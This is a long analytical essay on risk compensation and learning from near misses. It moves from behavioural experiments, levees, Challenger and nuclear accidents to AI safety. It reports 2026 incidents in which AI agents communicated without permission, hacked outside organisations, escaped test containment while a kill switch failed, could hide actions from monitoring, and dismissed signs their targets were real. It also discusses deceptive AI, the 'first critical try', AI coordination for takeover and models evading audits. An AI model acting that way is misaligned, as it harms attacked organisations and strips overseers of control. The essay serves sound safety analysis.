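Every gamble in these better-controlled experiments was a chance to win money. The worst that could happen in Nottingham was missing a prize of £16. People often treat losses differently from gains, so the results are only indirect evidence about disasters.

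The controls also remove sampling error, which people can't avoid outside the laboratory. Homeowners deciding whether to live on a floodplain have to act on incomplete samples, as do companies, and most of those samples contain too few disasters, however well people reason. Accurate statistics should correct people who have merely seen too few cases, but they may not help people who discount what they know.

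### Learning at about the right rate

An experiment from Resources for the Future also suggests that people learn better than the early studies implied. In Royal (2016), *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, participants chose whether to insure against an unlikely loss of income. On average, their choices were close to Bayesian, meaning they changed their estimate of the risk by about as much as the evidence justified. With enough experience, the median estimate settled at the true risk. The journal version also reports that participants gave old and recent outcomes equal weight, contrary to the idea that people mostly remember the latest ones.

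Participants weren't entirely rational. Like people in the microworld, they gave more weight to disasters that reduced their own earnings than to those that didn't. They also insured less often when they faced the same risk over many rounds than when they faced it once. Royal suggests that this is partly because people tend to repeat their previous choice.

Even people who learn well from experience can grow bolder during a calm. Suppose a careful person starts with a vague belief equivalent to having seen one disaster in 10 rounds. After 90 more rounds without a disaster, the estimate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and it makes sense to buy less insurance. If the true risk is 1 in 20, about 1 percent of people will still see 90 quiet rounds and will then underestimate the risk. If the true risk is 1 in 100, about 40 percent will see 90 quiet rounds, and their new estimate will be correct.

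People who already know the risk of a disaster can learn nothing more about it from a quiet period. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, the researchers told participants the probability and cost of a hurricane and said that neither would change. About 63 percent then behaved as expected utility theory predicts, weighing each outcome by its stated probability.

### Building behind levees

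Building on floodplains is the closest field case of risk compensation against a rare loss. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build on land they would otherwise have avoided. When a flood overtops or breaks the levee, more houses are in its path. Geographers call this the levee effect and usually trace the idea to Gilbert White's work on American floodplains in the 1940s.

Suppose a town floods once every 10 years and each flood does $10 million of damage, or $1 million a year on average. A new levee stops nine floods out of ten. If nobody builds anything, the average loss falls to $0.1 million a year. But the town grows until the flood that gets through, once in 100 years, does $60 million of damage. The average loss is then $0.6 million a year, and the offset is

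(0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56

The levee has still cut the average loss by 40 percent, but it has also made the worst flood six times as damaging. A town that can borrow and rebuild may reasonably accept that exchange. The average would be the wrong measure for a loss that nobody could recover from, because avoiding smaller losses could not make up for a single such event.

A levee also changes what residents experience. In terms of the microworld, it turns a village with frequent, small disasters into one with rare, large ones. Someone who lives for 30 years in a place that floods on average once a decade has only a 4 percent chance of never seeing a flood, compared with 74 percent if the place floods once a century. Residents who stay dry aren't necessarily wrong to think their own homes are safer, because they are. But their experience doesn't show them how much more the town as a whole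 now stands to lose.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved stronger defences. Suburbs spread across low ground to the east, and much of that land flooded when the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. National rules can further encourage building behind levees. American homeowners with mortgages must generally buy flood insurance in high-risk areas, but not behind a levee that officials accept as able to hold back a 1-in-100-year flood.

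It is hard to say how much of this growth the levees caused. Governments tend to protect land that is already valuable or about to become so, and American suburbs were growing in most directions after the war. If a protected town grows faster than an unprotected one, the levee may have attracted the growth, or the government may have built the levee because it expected the town to grow. To tell which, researchers would need to compare similar floodplains over decades, including the years before anyone built a levee. They can count houses without waiting for a flood, but they usually have to estimate the damage with a model because severe floods are so rare.

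Economists would add that greater flood damage doesn't prove that building near a river was a mistake. People who build there benefit from the land every year in return for a rare loss. The offset includes only the losses, just as Peltzman's calculation for car drivers left out the time they saved. The case that people build too much is stronger when others pay for the damage, or when buyers don't know that a levee can fail.

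Not all households ignore floods. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined the flood insurance choices of more than 100,000 American households. Expected utility theory predicts that they would choose high deductibles, the part of a loss that they pay themselves, and low coverage limits. Instead, they chose low deductibles and high limits, and models that allowed for distorted probabilities fitted these choices better. The study included only households that had bought flood insurance, so it leaves out those that never thought about floods.

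### Losses that leave people able to choose again

The main limit on applying these findings to the loss of control of advanced AI is that they come from losses people could recover from. Participants in the experiments could lose points or money and carry on. A flooded town still has neighbours and a government and can usually recover, and the countries that entered banking crises after years of calm markets also survived them. In the microworld, a direct hit changed people's behaviour most, near misses changed it much less, and disasters elsewhere didn't change it at all. Before a one-shot catastrophe, the only warnings people can have are the weaker kinds, such as near misses and disasters elsewhere.

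A student who had missed the 32-point loss could press the button again and might find it. Royal's participants came to make accurate estimates because they could live through the loss. Nobody can repeat a one-shot catastrophe, so longer sampling can't close the gap between experience and the true risk in the same way.

People might still overweight a catastrophe they have only read about, as the students who read the odds did. But those students were given exact probabilities, while AI developers have only estimates, which they can doubt or dismiss, and a growing record of releases that went well. Even with exact figures on the screen for all 400 rounds, participants in the microworld went back to the dangerous villages.

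Royal's participants were more careful when they had to decide only once, which suggests that it also matters whether people see a risk as a single decision or as part of a series. A company that releases a new model every few months has reason to see each release as part of a series, and may therefore take less care with the release that turns out to be the first critical try.

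## How organisations react to near misses and AI incidents

Organisations keep records, employ investigators and can change the rules for everyone at once, so they ought to learn more from near misses than the people in the village experiment did.

### Warning or reassurance

A near miss combines a dangerous event with a good outcome. People take it as a warning if they focus on the danger, or as proof that the system works if they focus on the outcome. Either interpretation can be right, depending on what they knew beforehand.

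Suppose a chemical company expects gas to leak from its plant about once in 100 years. It has no idea whether a leak would cause an explosion, so it puts the chance at 50 percent. Its estimate of the yearly risk of an explosion is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent

Over the next ten years there are three leaks and no explosion. A standard way of estimating a probability from a few cases, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary explosion and one imaginary escape to the record. The chance that a leak causes an explosion is then 1 in 5. But leaks now seem to happen about three times in ten years, so the yearly risk is

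0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent

The company has good reason to trust its last safeguard more than before, but the risk is 12 times what it had thought.

Suppose instead that a homeowner already knows that three hurricanes reach the town every ten years, but not how well the house would withstand one. If three hurricanes leave the house undamaged, only the estimated chance that a hurricane would damage it changes. The same rule lowers the estimated yearly risk of damage from 15 percent to 6, so the homeowner is right to feel safer.

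A near miss should alarm an organisation that did not expect the dangerous event, but it may reassure one that expected the event and had never tested its defences.

### Feeling safer with the same odds

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008). Under time pressure, the manager had skipped checks that might have revealed a design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly, and others read that it failed. A third group read about a near miss, in which the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and significantly lower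 after the failure.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to take the risk. These participants hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. In Klebelsberg's terms, their subjective safety had risen while their objective safety stayed the same. Near misses can therefore encourage people to take more risk, just as a safety measure can.

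The way a near miss is described can change whether people become more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people about preparing a household for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig in the path of a storm. People underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions when earlier storms looked like disasters that did not occur, but took more precautions when the storms looked like disasters that almost happened.

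Tinsley and colleagues distinguish resilient near misses from vulnerable ones. A storm that leaves a whole street untouched is a resilient near miss. One that drops a tree on a neighbour's empty car is a vulnerable near miss, because someone could have been sitting inside. The researchers counted only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, so their results don't cover crises that people averted by their own efforts.

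It isn't clear how much expertise helps people learn from near misses. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes related research in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. But AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, describes safety professionals as almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. People who investigate accidents for a living may have learned to see them this way when other experts have not.

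These experiments tested individuals who read about imaginary hazards. In an organisation, someone who sees an event as a lucky escape may have to argue with a colleague who sees it as a success, and the experiments don't show which view would win.

### The Space Shuttle's damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how NASA came to accept near misses involving the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned part of one, but the joint held.

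NASA's engineers studied the damage to the shuttle's O-rings, ran tests in which a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and pointed out that each joint had a second ring as a backup. They concluded that this kind of damage was an acceptable risk, and then judged later flights against that conclusion. When the damage grew worse, they repeated the process and accepted a little more. On a flight in 1985, gas burned past a main ring and damaged the backup for the first time. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the problem, then waived it for every flight that followed. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

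On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. They were worried because seals in the booster joints had been damaged on the coldest launch so far, but they didn't have enough data to prove that cold was the cause. Their managers overruled them, a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

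NASA was in the same position as the chemical company. Nobody had expected the rings to burn, so the burns should have raised NASA's estimate of the risk, but officials treated them mainly as evidence of how much damage a joint could survive. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had burned only a third of the way through, when the design allowed for no burning at all.

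The commission blamed a flawed decision process in which the most senior managers never heard the engineers' objections. Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience would not have saved the crew. Her account benefits from hindsight, because Shuttle engineers also accepted unexpected wear in many other parts that never caused an accident and so drew less attention.

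After *Challenger*, NASA stopped flying for 32 months and redesigned the joint, but it did not change how it thought about near misses. Insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank on most flights, and managers came to see this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and all seven astronauts died when the spacecraft returned to Earth.

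### Accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to study accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces, and asked whether organisations learn better when they handle weapons this dangerous.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The shooting set off alarms at other bases. The alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin was wired incorrectly and sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, but an officer stopped them before take-off. In 1979, a training scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on the live screens of the American warning system.

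In January 1966 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain. The United States reduced its flights of nuclear-armed bombers but did not stop them. Two years later another bomber, also carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed near Thule in Greenland. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, though there was no nuclear explosion. The United States ended the flights after this second crash.

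Sagan found that nuclear commands often learned little from near misses, or learned the wrong thing. Commanders tended to blame low-ranking staff, who then had a reason to hide mistakes. Secrecy kept other units from hearing about problems, and leaders could cite the absence of an explosion as proof that their safety systems worked.

Those leaders had a point, since no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident and safeguards stopped some of these events from going further. Sagan was arguing against scholars who believed that a well-run organisation with enough backups could operate almost without accidents. Both sides could cite the same record, because it contains dozens of dangerous events and no catastrophe.

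### Three AI incidents in 2026

In 2026 several AI systems broke into computers or escaped from their developers' test environments. These incidents caused losses for the organisations that were attacked, but they were near misses when treated as evidence about losing control of advanced AI.

| Incident | Date | What the developer stopped | Length of the pause | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
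| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Some research use of its best models, and training of models meant for release | Two weeks for that training, longer for the largest run | Work that met new security rules |
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April; found in July | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Brief for internal tests, several weeks for the training | Internal and outside tests, and most of the training, by 31 August |
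| An OpenAI research model reached the internet | 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training and internal use on 1 October, with internet access blocked |

OpenAI had warnings before the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after an outage, security staff closed the route they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July agents were online again, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. The leaders of the security response had not understood how important the agents' communication was, and had treated the earlier problem as a fault to repair rather than a near miss.

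Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI already had monitoring software that read its models' reasoning, but did not use it on the tests involved. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for rewards, and for all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the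 company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and the outage on 4 July.

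Anthropic learned of its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched 141,006 past test runs. The company began on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and had found all three break-ins by the next day. People in the microworld ignored disasters in other villages, but Anthropic responded within two days of a rival's disclosure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and by Google in September, the latter after a newspaper's inquiry.

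Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents within weeks. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real target. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to alignment, because the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had grown less comfortable with its models, unlike NASA, which grew more comfortable with its O-rings as it studied them.

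The company had also been cautious before anyone knew of the break-ins. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month because staff were adding them faster than reviewers could check them. The review flagged more than 10 percent of them. The company also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But this effort largely overlooked the tests run by outside partners, and in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms.

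The September incident began when an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. The training pause became public on 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presents the pause and that disclosure together, but TechSpot traces the pause to the escape on 20 September.

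During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the flaws the agents found. It said it knew of no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the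 fixes.

### Did the companies learn?

There is some evidence that they did. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. In September, the pause began on the day of the escape, going by the company's own count of 11 days. The new rules on monitoring and stopping a run also address the weaknesses that let the May warnings go unheeded.

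Anthropic's decision in November is harder to explain as a short-lived reaction to a scare. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

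But the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also gone public 11 days earlier and was asking the government to regulate the whole industry, so it had reasons to appear responsible as well as to act responsibly.

Other signs suggest the reaction was temporary. A model at OpenAI escaped again two months after the July attack, despite the new controls. The pauses were also short compared with NASA's 32 months, although software takes less time to repair than a rocket and NASA was responding to seven deaths. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Repeated pauses could be a healthy routine, like an airline grounding planes for inspection, or an early stage of the process Vaughan described, in which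 each escape that ends without disaster makes the next seem more normal.

Restarting work after a pause is not in itself risk compensation, since the companies had stopped only until the safeguards were ready. Suppose a company has one escape a month, and better containment would cut this to 0.2 if the amount of testing stayed the same. If the company then triples its testing because it trusts the containment, it will have 0.6 escapes a month. The offset is

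(0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

To judge how a company reacted to an incident, an outsider would need to know how much testing it did before and after, and why it did more. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published this.

What they have published is consistent with compensation but doesn't establish it. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it said it expected models to do most security work soon, which would allow safeguards to grow along with capability. That would give the company a reason to keep building more capable systems. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. But it had planned the run and the release before the attack, which delayed them both. In a September post, OpenAI stressed that the pause had not halted all research.

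AI itself may be speeding up AI development. UNN reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If development speeds up after a pause, AI assistance could be the reason, rather than the new safeguards.

The number of incidents is also a poor guide to whether safeguards work. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a wide review in July. Some of this activity happened before the new safeguards, and the company found it because it had started looking. The evidence covers two pauses at OpenAI, of 11 and 14 days, and a few months of events at companies that were all improving their models. That isn't enough to separate the effect of a safeguard from everything else that changed.

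### Would a warning shot change policy?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. People who worry about AI use this phrase for a smaller disaster that might persuade governments to act before a larger one. Many of them think governments will do little without such a disaster, and compare AI with nuclear power before Chernobyl or air travel before the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this view, most people's beliefs about danger depend on their emotions, so forecasts rarely affect them as much as disasters do.

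Others think this comparison is misleading. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack because their own lives were seldom at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else, so those who understood this would have the same reason to act as they would if a hostile power threatened war. A smaller disaster might not come first. These critics add that public concern grew quickly in 2026 without any large loss of life, and that job losses could create pressure to slow AI down.

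The history of nuclear weapons offers some support to both sides. Governments understood how destructive the weapons would be before anyone had seen one explode, so they took the danger seriously without needing a disaster. But the American government responded by hurrying to build the bomb first. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, a near miss, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but both went on enlarging their arsenals.

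Governments reacted similarly to the events of 2026, with more talk than restraint. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) described growing efforts by American lawmakers in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, but Condon reports that Trump believed the fears were overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The White House Accord that followed was voluntary.

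The companies asked for more restrictions than they got. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal law that would require outside testing and let a regulator block the release of models that were too dangerous. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. A few hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. As far as either company disclosed, all its pauses in 2026 were voluntary.

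The Hugging Face incident does not settle whether only a deadly disaster will move governments. People who believe this can point out that nobody died, but within five months the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry. Neither fact shows what a worse incident would have done.

How officials describe an incident may matter as much as how bad it was. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the US Department of Education. The department said it had found "no evidence of any impact". Both statements can be true, but the department's presents the incident as a disaster that did not occur rather than one that almost happened. In the hurricane experiments, people who saw a near miss that way took fewer precautions.

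## Whether survivable failures teach enough before the decisive attempt

OpenAI and Anthropic survived the incidents of 2026, learned at least part of what had gone wrong and changed their rules. Aviation became safe in much the same way, which suggests an objection to calling the loss of control of AI a one-shot catastrophe. Developers will probably meet many smaller failures before any system is powerful enough to cause the worst one. If they learn what they need to know from those failures, having no second chance at the decisive attempt will matter much less.

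### The first critical try

The best-known reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2022 he argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if misaligned. He accepted that developers would learn plenty from weaker systems before then, and thought people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they could try again after every disaster. Without those retries, he expected the lessons from weaker systems to leave too much out.

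Yudkowsky gave two main reasons to doubt that survivable failures would teach developers enough. First, developers can safely train and test a misaligned system only while it is too weak to do much harm, so any good behaviour they instil has to carry over to a situation in which the system has far more options. Second, some problems may first appear in very capable systems. One is deception, in which a system behaves well only so that its developers will trust it. Yudkowsky guessed that about half of the problems of superintelligent AI would first appear after deception did. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them and find solutions that still worked in the stronger system.

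He also thought time was short, because he expected several rivals to reach the same dangerous capability within about two years of the leader.

### A lander nobody could repair

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) rejected critics' common reading that he thought developers could learn nothing from weaker systems. He also denied ever proposing that researchers should get everything right from pure theory. He suggested "irretrievability" as a name that would be harder to misunderstand.

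One of his examples is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. No technician could reach it, so its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive messages, so the engineers couldn't send a correction. They tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

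The radio link let engineers fix many faults on the Mars lander, but once the link itself failed, they could no longer fix anything. AI developers have similar links in the form of monitoring, retraining and the power to shut a system down. These can fail too, as OpenAI's kill switch did in September 2026, although the company was still able to pause its systems. A misaligned AI might also attack them deliberately, whereas the lander's link was lost by accident during a battery update.

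One lost spacecraft isn't enough to estimate how often a means of recovery will fail. The faulty update was also an ordinary mistake made on Earth, which more careful checking might have caught, and the lander had worked for more than six years by then.

Yudkowsky's comparison with money better captures the difficulty with AI. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they know the larger sum is worth stealing. Likewise, people can be sure of surviving an experiment only if the AI system in it can't kill them, and a capable system may know this.

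### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the further claim that they can't learn from earlier experiments and failures, and thought Yudkowsky often blurred the two. Researchers already had unanswered theoretical questions and small-scale models of alignment failures to work on, and he expected them to learn a lot from ordinary trial and error. He also saw no reason to expect a sudden leap from safe to dangerous systems, since developers keep training as capability gradually rises.

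Christiano thought researchers could study deception in advance too. He argued that solving it would let them see and study later problems, and that if they failed, everyone would be dead before those problems mattered. This reply is persuasive only if a solution found in weaker systems keeps working in stronger ones. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, pointed out in 2022 that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers several chances to catch them and improve their methods.

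Failures usually force people to solve technical problems, but Christiano expected companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nothing would then force them to solve it until it was too late. Marks disagreed because many commercial uses may depend on alignment. For example, nobody would keep using an AI to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things.

This disagreement matters for risk compensation. If Marks is right, feedback from how a product handles contains real information about alignment, and customers will punish a company that neglects alignment. If Christiano is right, a product can sell well and make its developers more confident while the most important problem remains unsolved.

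In a 2026 comment on *Irretrievability*, Marks wrote that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work on weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. This work includes alignment research, strengthening society's defences and getting the weaker AIs to do useful safety research. How much it helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones.

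### Four kinds of decisive advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that drinking from a bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, because a person who is wrong about whether it contains poison can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely, so the lack of a second chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from doubt that developers can practise this way, especially if systems try to mislead them.

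He ties the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which AI systems have when they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What AI systems could do | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
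| Coordination | Several systems could take over together and are able to cooperate | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and prevent them from cooperating |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems could disempower people by seeking power at around the same time, without cooperating | Very hard, because blocking communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems could do the same over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

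Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from ever having a unilateral advantage. A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, because people may need powerful AIs to defend them against other powerful AIs. OpenAI's agents were communicating without permission before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so preventing cooperation is already a practical problem.

The four kinds leave different amounts of room for learning. If an AI escapes in one country and another escapes six months later somewhere else, people may have regained control of the first by then and learned how it got out. That is much closer to how airlines learn from crashes than a takeover by one system would be. But people may not recognise a critical try while it is happening, and surviving one doesn't rule out another with a stronger system.

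### How much has to carry over

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Marks agree that there will be a critical try and that weaker systems can teach developers something useful before it. They disagree about how well those lessons will apply to stronger systems. As Marks and another participant in the 2026 discussion noted, this is a disagreement about degree.

A simple calculation shows why the amount matters. Suppose 20 different problems could each cause a catastrophe in a very capable system. Developers fix every problem that shows up in weaker systems, and each remaining problem has a 10 percent chance of being fatal. The chance of survival is

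survival = 0.9^(number of problems not seen in advance)

If developers see none of the 20 problems in advance, the chance of survival is 12 percent. It rises to 35 percent if they see 10 and to 81 percent if they see 18. Seeing 10 nearly triples the chance of survival, which supports Marks's view that preparation matters, but catastrophe is still more likely than not, as Yudkowsky fears. These estimates are optimistic because the calculation assumes that every fix made in a weaker system also works in a stronger one.

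Researchers could test whether lessons from earlier models apply to new ones. Before training each new model, they could use what they learned from earlier ones to write down which failures they expect and which of their fixes should still work. If their predictions held up over several generations, Christiano's position would look stronger. Unexpected failures, or old ones that came back after a fix, would favour Yudkowsky's. It would also help to know whether early attempts at deception are clumsy, and whether detection methods improve as fast as the deception does.

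The events of 2026 offer some support to each side. Anthropic's audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the break-ins, so lessons failed to transfer even from one kind of test to another in the same models, a much smaller step than the one to superintelligence. But the companies discovered these problems while they could still act on them, as Christiano and Carlsmith expected.

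Even a long run of correct predictions would cover only the steps people had survived. The final step could differ because it would be the first in which an AI had a real chance of taking over.

### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan that depends on learning from repeated failures. Developers train a model and audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change the process and try again. Once they see no more warning signs, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

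Anthropic gave a modest example from its own work. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found them cheating on coding tasks, and partially corrected this by adjusting their training.

The plan relies on catching misalignment, which Anthropic considers much easier than understanding it well enough to prevent it. But repeating the same tests creates selection pressure, because developers reject the models that fail and keep the first one that passes, which may just be good at avoiding detection.

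Suppose, in the worst case, that training always produces a misaligned model, and that each test independently has a one-in-four chance of missing the problem. With two tests, one model in 16 passes both, so there is a 48 percent chance that a misaligned model gets through within ten rounds of training and testing. With six tests, only one model in 4,096 passes them all, and the chance is about 0.2 percent after ten rounds but 22 percent after a thousand. Anthropic similarly thinks that developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times if they had excellent versions of all its proposed methods, but that a handful of rounds could lead to failure if they had only two or three of them.

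These figures depend on the tests being independent. A model that could tell when it was being tested might pass all six for that reason alone. A clean result after 99 failures should also reassure developers far less than one on the first attempt, even though the final reports may look identical.

Anthropic also proposes that researchers who know all the tests should try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests aren't good enough. If they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

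Anthropic designed the plan for systems roughly as capable as human experts. It expects the plan's assumptions to start failing once systems reason far better than people, since they might get around the tests in ways no human would think of. By then it hopes to have trustworthy AI systems that can help research the next step. If developers use the plan to decide which of those systems to trust, any misaligned model it fails to catch could sabotage work on its successors.

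### The climber who is certain to fall

If developers need small failures to learn from, preventing those failures might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, make a related argument about the size of the first failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks an onlooker for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. Refusing would be kinder, because she would break a few bones now instead of dying in a fall from higher up.

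In the argument, AI's power takes the place of height, and it rests on three main assumptions:

1. A failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

If all three are true, safety measures make the expected outcome worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for people who favour safety work to solve. It differs from risk compensation because nobody has to respond to the safety measure. AI becomes more powerful in any case, and the measure only delays the failure. They add that compensation could make things worse, because AI that seems safe may attract more funding, which would bring a catastrophe closer.

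The assumption that failure is certain does most of the work. Suppose AI would fail at power level 4 without a safety measure and at level 10 with one, and the damage is the square of the power level. If failure is certain, the measure raises the damage from 16 to 100. But if the measure has a chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected damage is

expected damage = (1 − chance of preventing failure) × 100

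The measure is then worthwhile if that chance is more than 84 percent, or more than 60 percent if damage rises only in proportion to power. The argument therefore still holds if failure is slightly less than certain.

Long-term survival is possible if the risk of failure falls fast enough, as with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of a failure is 63 percent over a century and nearly 100 percent over a thousand years. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance of failure never rises above about 2 percent.

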